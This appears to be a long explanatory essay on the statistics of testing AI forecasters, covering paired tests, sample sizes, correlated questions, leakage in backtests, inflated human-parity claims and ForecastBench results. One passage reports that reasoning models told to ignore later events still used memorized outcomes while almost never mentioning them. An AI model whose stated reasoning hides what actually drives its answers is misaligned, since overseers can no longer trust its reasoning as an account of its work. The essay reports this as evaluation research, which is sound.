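The standard test scores both forecasters on the same questions. If X is the outcome (0 or 1), f the forecaster's probability and g the baseline's, the forecaster's lead on a question is

lead = (g − X)² − (f − X)²

The lead is positive when the forecaster did better. The standard error of the average lead is the standard deviation of the leads (their typical distance from the average) divided by the square root of the number of questions. If two forecasters are equally good, the average lead will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat an average that far from zero as evidence of a real difference.

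Pairing, which means taking the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question before averaging, removes much of the noise. A surprising outcome worsens the score of everyone who thought it unlikely, so it has little effect on the gap between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for all comparisons of AI models on shared questions.

Comparing two models question by question can make a gap between their scores much easier to distinguish from chance. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 334 Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 with a standard error of 0.010, and GPT-4.1 had 0.154 with a standard error of 0.014. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap of 0.019 has a standard error of 0.017 and could easily be chance. If the models' scores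 on each question had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the paired difference would be 0.008, and the gap would be more than twice that.

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the average lead without a formula. A computer draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, keeping both forecasters' scores for each question together. It repeats this thousands of times and records the average lead each time. The middle 95% of those averages is a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true lead. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but it is useful for more complicated scores and ways of choosing questions.

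### The sample-size formula

Before collecting forecasts, researchers can calculate how many questions they need. They must choose a significance level, which is the chance of finding a difference between equally good forecasters, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, Miller's formula becomes

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the lead ÷ (average lead)²

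The first factor is about 7.85. Halving the average lead while the variance stays the same quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the lead.

In *Foresight Arena*, a project to test AI forecasters against prediction markets, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive the variance of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores on a single question. If the true probability is p and the forecasts are f and g, the variance is 4p(1 − p)(f − g)². Identical forecasts always tie, and the further apart the forecasts are, the more the difference in scores depends on the outcome.

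Here is the calculation for the questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 40% and 60%, where a perfect forecaster competes with a constant 50%:

1. On a question with a true probability of 60%, the perfect forecaster leads by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 if the event happens and trails by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 if it does not. The expected lead is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01.
2. In general the expected lead is (p − 0.5)². Its average over the whole range is the available gain on these questions, 0.00333.
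3. The variance of the lead at 60% is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.0096. Averaged over the range, it is 0.00325. The expected lead also differs from question to question, which adds 0.00001, for a total of 0.00326. The standard deviation is 0.057, about 17 times the average lead.
4. The number of questions is 7.85 × 0.00326 ÷ 0.00333², or about 2,300.

So even a perfect forecaster would need about 2,300 independent questions. The number falls quickly when the questions are less noisy.

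| True probabilities, spread evenly | Best Brier score | Average lead over 50% | Standard deviation of the lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 0.2467 | 0.0033 | 0.057 | 2,300 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.2367 | 0.0133 | 0.110 | 540 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.2200 | 0.0300 | 0.156 | 210 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.197 | 44 |

It takes fewer questions to show that forecasts contain some information than to show that they beat the baseline. Any forecast f other than 50% incurs a penalty of (f − 0.5)² compared with always saying 50%, which MacKay compares to a stake in a bet. The forecaster makes up for this penalty only if the outcomes tend to fall on the predicted side. The perfect forecaster's average gain is 0.0067 before subtracting an average penalty of 0.0033. The effect is therefore twice as large when testing whether the gain before the penalty is above zero as when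 testing against the baseline, so the test needs about 580 questions instead of 2,300. A forecaster who doubles every true probability's distance from 50% would pass this test with enough questions, but would never reliably beat the baseline.

Beating a market is usually harder than beating a constant 50%, because the possible lead is smaller. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that the forecaster and the market typically differ by 15 points on questions close to 50%. Under that assumption, a one-sided test needs about 350 questions to detect a lead of 0.02, about 1,400 for 0.01 and about 5,600 for 0.005. They also simulated 350 questions with three artificial forecasters whose forecasts depended on the true probabilities instead of the market price. All three beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but chance could explain each of these leads.

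### Correlated questions

The formula assumes independent questions, but one event can settle many questions at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 stocks a 55% chance of rising this month. If the whole market rises, most of those forecasts will do well, but together they are little more evidence of skill than one good guess about the market.

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry as much evidence. For n questions whose leads have an average correlation of ρ with one another, it is

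effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 stocks and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. With 1,000 stocks it is 9.9, and it can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10. If the questions instead come in many unrelated groups, the formula gives the effective size of each group, with n as the number of questions in the group, and the total is the sum of these sizes. If the 40%-to-60% questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the perfect forecaster would need 2.8 times as many as if they were independent, or about 6,400.

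AI test designers often create such groups. In the original version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), each question generated from a data series requires eight forecasts that differ only in their date, from a week to ten years ahead. If the leads on these forecasts had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the eight would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent forecasts.

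*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of AI models on industrial maintenance, has more than 5,000 questions, but its designers derived them from a much smaller set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. A model's results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so the full test gives only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error for a model's accuracy from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to separate the three leading models.

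One remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much the leads within each group move together. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test. Another is a bootstrap that draws whole groups of questions instead of single ones. Both remedies work only if the groups are independent. A single recession can affect questions about unemployment, stock prices and elections, so grouping questions by topic may not be enough.

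Asking an AI model the same question many times does not add independent questions either. In Miller's example of a test with 198 right-or-wrong questions, the smallest detectable gap between two models is 13.2 percentage points. Collecting ten answers per question from each model lowers it to 7.5 points, but more answers could not lower it below about 6.6. For forecasts, repeated answers also don't reduce the luck in the outcomes, because each event happens only once.

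### Testing many forecasters at once

If 100 forecasters are no better than the baseline and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, about five will pass. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The best of 100 equally skilled forecasters typically scores about 2.5 standard errors above the average just by luck, a result that would look like strong evidence of skill in a forecaster tested alone.

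Suppose ten of the 100 have skill and the test has 80% power. About eight of the skilled forecasters will pass, and so will 4.5 of the 90 others, so 36% of those who pass will have no skill. If only one of the 100 is skilled, that share rises to 86%.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false pass to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real difference) with 0.05 ÷ 100, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 99, and so on, passing forecasters until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 100, and passes the k forecasters with the smallest p-values.

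The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a sensible way to pick a group of promising forecasters for further testing. Holm's method is better when a single false claim would be a serious problem, but it needs more data. The perfect forecaster on the 40%-to-60% questions would need about 5,500 questions instead of 2,300 to reach the strictest threshold, 0.0005, with 80% power.

Either correction works only if it counts every test, including unreported ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore corrects for all pairs of models in a comparison, not just the pairs a user might want to report.

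### Question sets of different difficulty

Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, are misleading when forecasters answer different questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0.2467 on questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 40% to 60%. A forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 20 points scores 0.1667 + 0.2² = 0.2067 on questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the much worse forecaster appears to be ahead by 0.04.

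Difficulty adjustment tries to correct for this. The version that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes, which ForecastBench uses, is

adjusted score = score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose A scores 0.10 on questions with a difficulty of 0.08, B scores 0.18 on questions with a difficulty of 0.22, and the average difficulty is 0.15. The adjusted scores are 0.17 for A and 0.11 for B, so B is the better forecaster even though A has the better raw score.

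*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) measures a question's difficulty by the average Brier score of all the AI systems that answered it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench uses the market's own Brier score for market questions. For questions from data series, it fits a model in which each score is the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question.

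Subtracting difficulty corrects for how high scores tend to be on a set of questions, but not for how much a good forecaster can gain on them. On the 40%-to-60% questions, nobody can expect to beat a constant 50% forecast by more than 0.0033. On the questions spread from 0% to 100%, a mediocre forecaster who captures half of the available gain beats the constant 50% forecast by 0.042. MacKay concludes that scores from tournaments on events with different frequencies cannot be compared fairly. Adjustment is more trustworthy when many forecasters have answered questions from both sets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer entirely different ones. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters'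 predictions. When two forecasters have enough questions in common, a paired test on those questions is better than any adjustment.

### The M6 competition

Financial markets show these problems together, because any skilled forecaster there would be only slightly more accurate than chance. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which teams forecast the returns of 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a stock. In each of 12 four-week rounds starting in March 2022, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on.

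The baseline gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, only 38 (23%) scored better than the baseline over the whole year. Teams also chose portfolios, and 47 of them beat a baseline that invested equally in all 100 assets. Eleven teams beat both baselines, and none of them improved on the forecasting baseline by more than 2.2%.

Three teams beat the forecasting baseline in all 12 rounds. If each of the 163 teams had an even chance in each round, the expected number of such teams would be 163 ÷ 2¹², or 0.04, so those three probably had some real skill. But they may not have known which prices would rise, because a team could beat the baseline just by knowing that assets with volatile prices are more likely than others to land in the top or bottom fifth. Teams' forecasting scores had almost no correlation with their portfolio scores.

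The investment results look like luck. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the teams' risk-adjusted returns were consistent with equal skill. In simulations of 163 equally skilled teams, the standard test found a difference in skill every time, because one year is too short for its usual approximation. Replacing the approximation with a bootstrap fixed this and gave a p-value of 0.926 for the real results. In simulated contests where every team chose its portfolio at random, the cutoff score for the top 1% averaged 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real contest.

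Some teams may still have had skill. Staněk also simulated a team able to earn almost twice the market's return for the same risk, and it finished in the top ten only 15% of the time. The contest lasted a single year and market movements affected all the assets, so each team's 1,200 forecasts provided far less evidence than 1,200 independent ones would.

### Small edges that are worth having

A forecasting edge can be valuable even when it is too small to show up in accuracy. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) studied forecasts of how much American stocks would earn above the interest on safe investments. One forecast, based on the ratio of companies' average earnings over ten years to their stock prices, had a held-out R² of 0.43% for monthly returns. Its typical error was only 0.2% smaller than that of always predicting the historical average.

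To see what this is worth, imagine an investor who divides money between stocks and a safe investment. Without a forecast, the investor always keeps the same share in stocks, and the average gain is proportional to S². Here S is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. With a forecast, the investor buys more stocks when the expected return is high, and the average gain is proportional to (S² + R²) ÷ (1 − R²). When both numbers are small,

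proportional increase in average gain ≈ R² ÷ S²

The monthly Sharpe ratio of American stocks since 1871 was 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. The increase in return is therefore 0.43 ÷ 1.2, or about 36%. For a moderately cautious investor, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year. Part of the increase compensates for extra risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs, but even a very small R² can be worth a lot of money.

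Proving that such an edge exists is much harder than using it. By the same reasoning as for the yes/no questions, a test with 80% power would need about 7,300 months of returns, or 600 years, to show that a forecast with an R² of 0.43% has a smaller squared error than the historical average.

This helps explain a long dispute over whether stock returns can be predicted. Goyal and Welch found that models for predicting returns had performed poorly for 30 years and would not have helped investors. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their study, Campbell and Thompson replied that a variable that truly predicts returns can easily do badly for a long time. A forecast with a true R² of 0.43% has roughly a one-in-four chance of doing worse than the historical average over 30 years. But a useless variable can also do well for decades, so the noise makes it equally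 hard to defend a forecast. Campbell and Thompson add that a large R² should make investors suspicious, since anyone who had such a forecast could become implausibly rich.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

A test that finds no significant difference between forecasters may have had too few questions. With 200 of the 40%-to-60% questions, a perfect forecaster has only a 13% chance of showing a significant lead over one who always answers 50%, and a 20% chance of scoring worse. Finding no significant difference would therefore not justify reporting the two as equally good.

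This mistake is easy to make in forecasting research. Lu notes that an early finding that a group of language models rivaled a human crowd was based on only about 30 questions. On Metaculus in summer 2026, professionals led the best bots by a margin within the range of chance, but that does not show that the two groups are equal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used 179 questions to look for signs that language models' errors had spread to human forecasters. It estimated an effect of 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073, so the data are consistent with no effect and with one three times the estimate. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.023 would have taken about 500 questions.

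Showing that two forecasters are about equally good requires an equivalence test. Before seeing any scores, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate one forecaster's average lead over the other and its 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, they can conclude that the forecasters are equivalent, with at most about a 5% chance of error. If the interval extends past the margin and includes zero, the result is inconclusive.

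*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests to check whether a language model's behavior has changed. It also compares two samples from the same model, where a sound test should show no difference. Forecasting researchers could run the same check by giving one AI system the same questions twice.

For two equally good forecasters and 80% power, the sample-size formula is

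questions needed = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of the lead ÷ margin²

If two forecasters typically differ by 10 points on questions near 50%, the variance of the lead is about 0.01. With a margin of 0.01, it takes about 860 independent questions to tell skill from luck.

Choosing the margin for an equivalence test is hard. A margin of 0.01 in Brier score is three times the whole available gain on the 40%-to-60% questions, so with enough questions, a constant forecast of 50% would pass as equivalent to a perfect forecaster. It is better to set the margin as a fraction of the available gain, which requires an estimate of the ceiling. A quarter of the gain on these questions is 0.0008. Two equally good forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by three percentage points would need about 11,000 independent questions to show that they are equivalent within that margin.

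## Checking that apparent skill is real

A forecaster with no skill can beat a baseline by more than luck could explain if information about the outcomes has leaked to it. This leakage is hard to keep out of tests of AI forecasters. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if on an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways such tests go wrong, and researchers have since measured how much some of these problems inflate scores.

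### Outcomes memorized in training

A language model learns from text written up to its training cutoff, so it may remember who won an earlier election. Some researchers try to prevent this by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, some settled before all nine cutoffs and the rest after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the earlier questions were hardly any easier. Telling the models to use only what people knew before January 2023 closed just 48% of the gap.

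Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events when told not to use them, but they had a larger gap between earlier and later questions than the other models did.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can be a misleading test for leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, because models know more about the world around their cutoff than about later periods. Equal scores before and after a cutoff do not rule out leakage either, since leakage may be offsetting a difference in difficulty.

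Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the model's knowledge cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in the same way. Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 Brier points at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, measured against forecasts that related models had made in real time. They found no significant jump for several other models, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11 points.

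A model can benefit from leakage without clearly remembering the answer. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome, the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² of what it was, so moving halfway removes 75% of it. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. One revealing document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the most they tested, the gain was about 13 times as large on the questions the other copy forecast worst as on those it forecast best.

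### Search results from after the event

Many AI forecasters search the web, and researchers running a backtest usually limit the search to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 settled Metaculus questions. Google's date filter let through at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%.

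Pages dated before the forecast can reveal the outcome in several ways:

- Editors update old pages. One missile database first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023.
- Websites add new links to old articles. A 2016 article carried a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages carry the wrong date. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
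- A long list of events can reveal that something did not happen. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 showed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions from 2025, giving it pages with different amounts of leakage. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at or stated the answer. They had chosen questions whose answers the search had found, so leakage would inflate scores less in an ordinary backtest. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found 25 leaks in a hand check of 502 search results, and removing the questions that an automated judge had flagged changed the system's Brier score by only 0.17%.

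Filtering search results by date also doesn't stop later events from affecting their ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology ranked high, though few people outside China would have had a reason to look for the institute before the pandemic.

The best safeguard is an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined such an archive with live search and used a separate AI model to reject any page that contained later information. They did not give that model the question or the answer. A filter with access to the answer can distort the evidence, for example by removing a genuine early prediction because it turned out to be right. To check for memorized outcomes, they also ran the forecasting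 models without search. The best Brier score was about 0.20, which rules out widespread memorization but not partial memorization.

Careful backtests can come close to live results. *FinForesight* (2026) tested two models on two kinds of financial question and found that scores from filtered backtests differed from live scores by at most 0.027.

In finance, a timing error of a few hours can make a losing trading rule look profitable. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, but it was trading at the afternoon closing price on news that came out that evening. When it could trade only at the next market opening after a headline appeared, it lost 0.067% per trade.

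### Questions that hint at their answers

A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer had to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset had this problem, and at least 10% in another.

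Questions that researchers write from news articles have a related flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

To check whether the wording of questions gives away the answers, researchers can train a weak model on the wording alone. Paleka and colleagues did this with a small language model from 2021, which could not have known the outcomes. It got up to 80% right on four-option questions from the news dataset, where guessing would get 25%. On yes/no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these smaller gains would be a serious problem where the best achievable accuracy is about 55%. Researchers should also drop any question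 if one of its possible answers could not have been confirmed by the scoring date.

### Human-level claims from 2024

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, September 2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong discussion, the bot was right 87.7% of the time on 177 past events, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

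The bot's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It pulled ahead, at 0.0934, only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a correction that adjusts every probability with the same fitted formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and the developers choose a and b to fit past outcomes. This correction is a legitimate way to fix overconfidence, but they did not apply it to the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016, about nine times FiveThirtyNine's lead of 0.0018. A fair comparison would correct both sides, fitting each correction on older questions, or correct neither. The lead was also far too small to distinguish from luck with 177 questions.

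The result did not hold up on new questions. Danny Halawi, who led another 2024 paper on AI forecasting, ran the same code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about events after the cutoff date the developers had assumed. One example was Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the House in late October 2023, which was the subject of one of the test questions.

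Other papers from that year made weaker claims than the publicity suggested. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) recounts that Halawi's own system came close to non-expert humans in backtests, and that the small study Lu mentions found no significant difference between 12 models and a human crowd. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, published a rebuttal, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*.

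Paleka and colleagues say that nobody can trust the results without ruling out the flaws, though they say they have not proved that the flaws inflated any particular result. An AI can also match a crowd by copying its forecast or a market price, so they recommend measuring how much the AI improves on the crowd.

### The best run or the best period

Even with no leakage, developers can make a system look skilled by reporting only its best results. In tests of AI trading agents, Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in a random setting, had returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of ten such runs would typically beat the average run by about 7 points. By comparison, the best and worst models in the test were 8.7 points apart in 2026.

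Choosing a favorable test period can also create the appearance of skill. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes early studies that tested AI trading strategies on three to eight stocks over a few months. When researchers tested such strategies on more than 100 stocks over 20 years, most of the reported advantages disappeared.

Contests can reward gambling for the same reason. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden event, such as an election result, is equally likely to set the probability of every outcome to 2/3 or to 1/3. An honest forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always says 2/3 scores 0.222 if the probability is 2/3 and 0.333 if it is 1/3, for an average of 0.278. This gambler forecasts worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. In a long contest where some gamblers always say 2/3 and others always say 1/3,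 the honest forecaster would almost never win.

Running several tests that start on different dates exposes gambles on a single event, such as an election, because one lucky guess cannot help in all of them. Developers should also report the number of runs and the average result.

### The ceiling as an alarm

An estimate of the best achievable accuracy can reveal leakage that nobody thought to look for. Suppose the estimate for a domain is 55%, and an AI system is right 62% of the time. If luck can't explain the difference, either answers have leaked or the estimate is too low.

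The first step is to rule out luck. With 100 independent questions, an accuracy of 62% is only about 1.4 standard errors above 55%, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the same gap is more than four standard errors.

When the best achievable accuracy is close to chance, a small leak of the answers can push a system's score above it. For example, on the questions with true probabilities between 40% and 60%, a perfect forecaster would be right 55% of the time. A system that knew the answers to 16% of these questions and forecast the rest perfectly would be right 62% of the time. Moving a perfect forecaster's probabilities just 3% of the way toward the actual outcomes would raise its accuracy to about 63%, because many of the probabilities are so close to 50% that a small shift turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

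In trading research, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, which way individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Accuracy that high should raise suspicion in a field where 55% is a striking success. The correlation between the model's ranking of the stocks and their actual ranking was 0.69 for 2022 but only 0.25 after its training cutoff, with a margin of error that included zero. This suggests that the model was mostly remembering the 2022 results.

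The table shows tests that help tell leakage from a ceiling estimate that is too low.

| Test | If answers leaked | If the ceiling estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about events that have not happened yet | Accuracy falls to 55% or lower | Accuracy stays near 62% |
| Allow only pages saved before the forecast date | Accuracy falls, if the leak came from search | Accuracy changes little |
| Compare errors just before and after the training cutoff | Errors jump, if the leak came from training | Errors change gradually |
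| Give the suspected extra information to another forecaster | There is no legitimate information to share | The other forecaster may also beat 55% |

New events provide the strongest test. A test needs about 400 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that a system with a true accuracy of 62% is above 55%.

A score above the estimated accuracy ceiling is a stronger warning sign if researchers estimated the ceiling by replaying the same situation many times. A forecaster could legitimately beat that estimate only by using information about what happened after the replays began. Ceilings estimated from entropy are weaker evidence, since neural networks have legitimately beaten them when predicting people's movements.

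A system can score below the ceiling even when some of the test's answers have leaked. If a system with no forecasting skill knew the answers to 8% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would be right 54% of the time, which would look like nearly the best forecasting possible.

### What trading profits show

Live trading avoids most kinds of leakage, because the outcome does not exist yet. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a claim by the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting startup, that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes both claims. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replied for Good Judgment that the excitement went well beyond what anyone had measured.

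If the Kalshi claim is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation for a single account's gains. At fair prices, a trader without an edge has at most a 35 in 2 million chance (about 1 in 57,000) of turning $35 into $2 million, whatever the betting strategy. This assumes nobody added money to the account. The gains would also be weaker evidence of skill if tens of thousands of people had tried something similar, because we would hear only about the one who succeeded.

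But modest forecasting skill could be enough to make the profit. Suppose an AI finds bets that pay even money but have a 55% chance of winning, and stakes 10% of its balance on each. Its balance would typically grow by about 0.5% per bet, ignoring fees. At that rate, about 2,200 bets made one after another, or ten a day for seven months, would turn $35 into $2 million. This growth would last only until the bets became too large for the market.

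Much of that edge could come from speed. Alexander points out that a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week. The AI might also react to news before other traders do, even if they would eventually reach the same forecast. The founder said he could not repeat the result because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs had started to compete with it.

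Profits in the stock market can also come from a general rise in prices rather than from skill. Wang ran 91 tests of six AI models and found that exposure to the overall market and to types of stock, such as fast-growing companies, accounted for 78% of the return in the typical test. No test showed a significant return beyond that. The models' choices did about as well as random stocks picked from the same industry on the same day.

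To settle the Kalshi claim, Preseen would need to publish complete records for every account it had used, including deposits, withdrawals and any accounts that lost money. These would show whether the $2 million account was one success among many failures. To separate speed from skill, Preseen would also need to publish a time-stamped probability for each market the AI considered, along with the price at that moment and a day later. If the bets would still have been profitable at the later prices, speed could not be the main reason for the profit. Trading for a further period, with the starting balance and end date announced in advance, would test whether the edge persists.

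### A checklist for a sound test

- Write the questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and set a date by which every possible answer can be confirmed.
- Record each forecast with a time stamp that nobody can change, along with any market price available at that moment.
- Fix the model, search tools, instructions and recalibration before the first question, and treat any later version as a new entry.
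- Give human and AI forecasts the same chance to be recalibrated.
- Choose the number of questions and the end date in advance, and report every run, period and unanswered question.

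## Comparing AI forecasters with market prices and superforecasters

A test that follows these rules can show that an AI forecaster beats a simple baseline. Researchers can't measure the best achievable score for elections, wars and interest rates, so they judge how good the AI is by comparing it with the strongest forecasters they can find. Astral Codex Ten points out that a ranking of forecasters shows how good they are in absolute terms only if it includes groups whose abilities people already roughly know, such as the general public or CIA analysts.

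Expert status is a poor guide to who forecasts well. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Researchers now look at track records instead. AI forecasters are commonly compared with superforecasters, who are people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The other common reference is the price on a prediction market, which combines the views of everyone who trades there.

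### What a tie means

If an AI reliably beats a reference forecast, it has information or judgment that the reference lacks. A tie is harder to interpret. A tie with superforecasters means that the AI forecast about as well as those people did under the conditions of the test, which may have given them little time or no chance to confer. A tie with a market may not be evidence of skill if the AI copied the price.

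Averaging the two forecasts helps tell a copy from an independent forecast. If the AI says f and the market says g, then on every question

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (f − g)² ÷ 4

Suppose the AI and the market have the same Brier score over many questions, but their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points. The average of the two forecasts then beats both by 0.1² ÷ 4, or 0.0025, so the AI's forecasts either contain information that the price leaves out or correct a bias in it. Averaging would not change the score if the AI copied the price.

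### How ForecastBench scores its entrants

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with both market prices and superforecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models cannot have memorized the answers, because nobody knows the outcomes when the models forecast.

Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half, the dataset questions, from templates and public data series on subjects such as economic statistics, armed conflict and share prices. The other half, the market questions, come from four platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Entrants can see each market question's price from the day the organizers assembled the set, ten days before the forecasts are due. On the main leaderboard, entrants may also use web search, extra training or several models at once.

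Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the scoring rule through the benchmark's published code. For market questions, the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the due date. Before ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty, the adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's deficit against that price, and it is negative for anyone who beats the price. ForecastBench converts the final result to the Brier Index, a scale that the institute introduced in March 2026:

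Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Because of the square root, lowering the Brier score by 0.01 adds about 1 point to the index when the score starts at 0.25, but 2.4 points when it starts at 0.05. Near chance, skill is as hard to see in the index as in the Brier score. On the questions with true probabilities between 40% and 60%, a forecaster who gave the true probabilities would have an index of 50.3.

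### The July 2026 parity finding

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model evaluate their reasoning and produce a final probability. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, as was the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

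The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is near the usual 5% threshold, but that does not show that the systems match the superforecasters, and a p-value of 0.14 is mild evidence of a real gap. The case for equal accuracy is much better for Cassi than for xAI or Google DeepMind.

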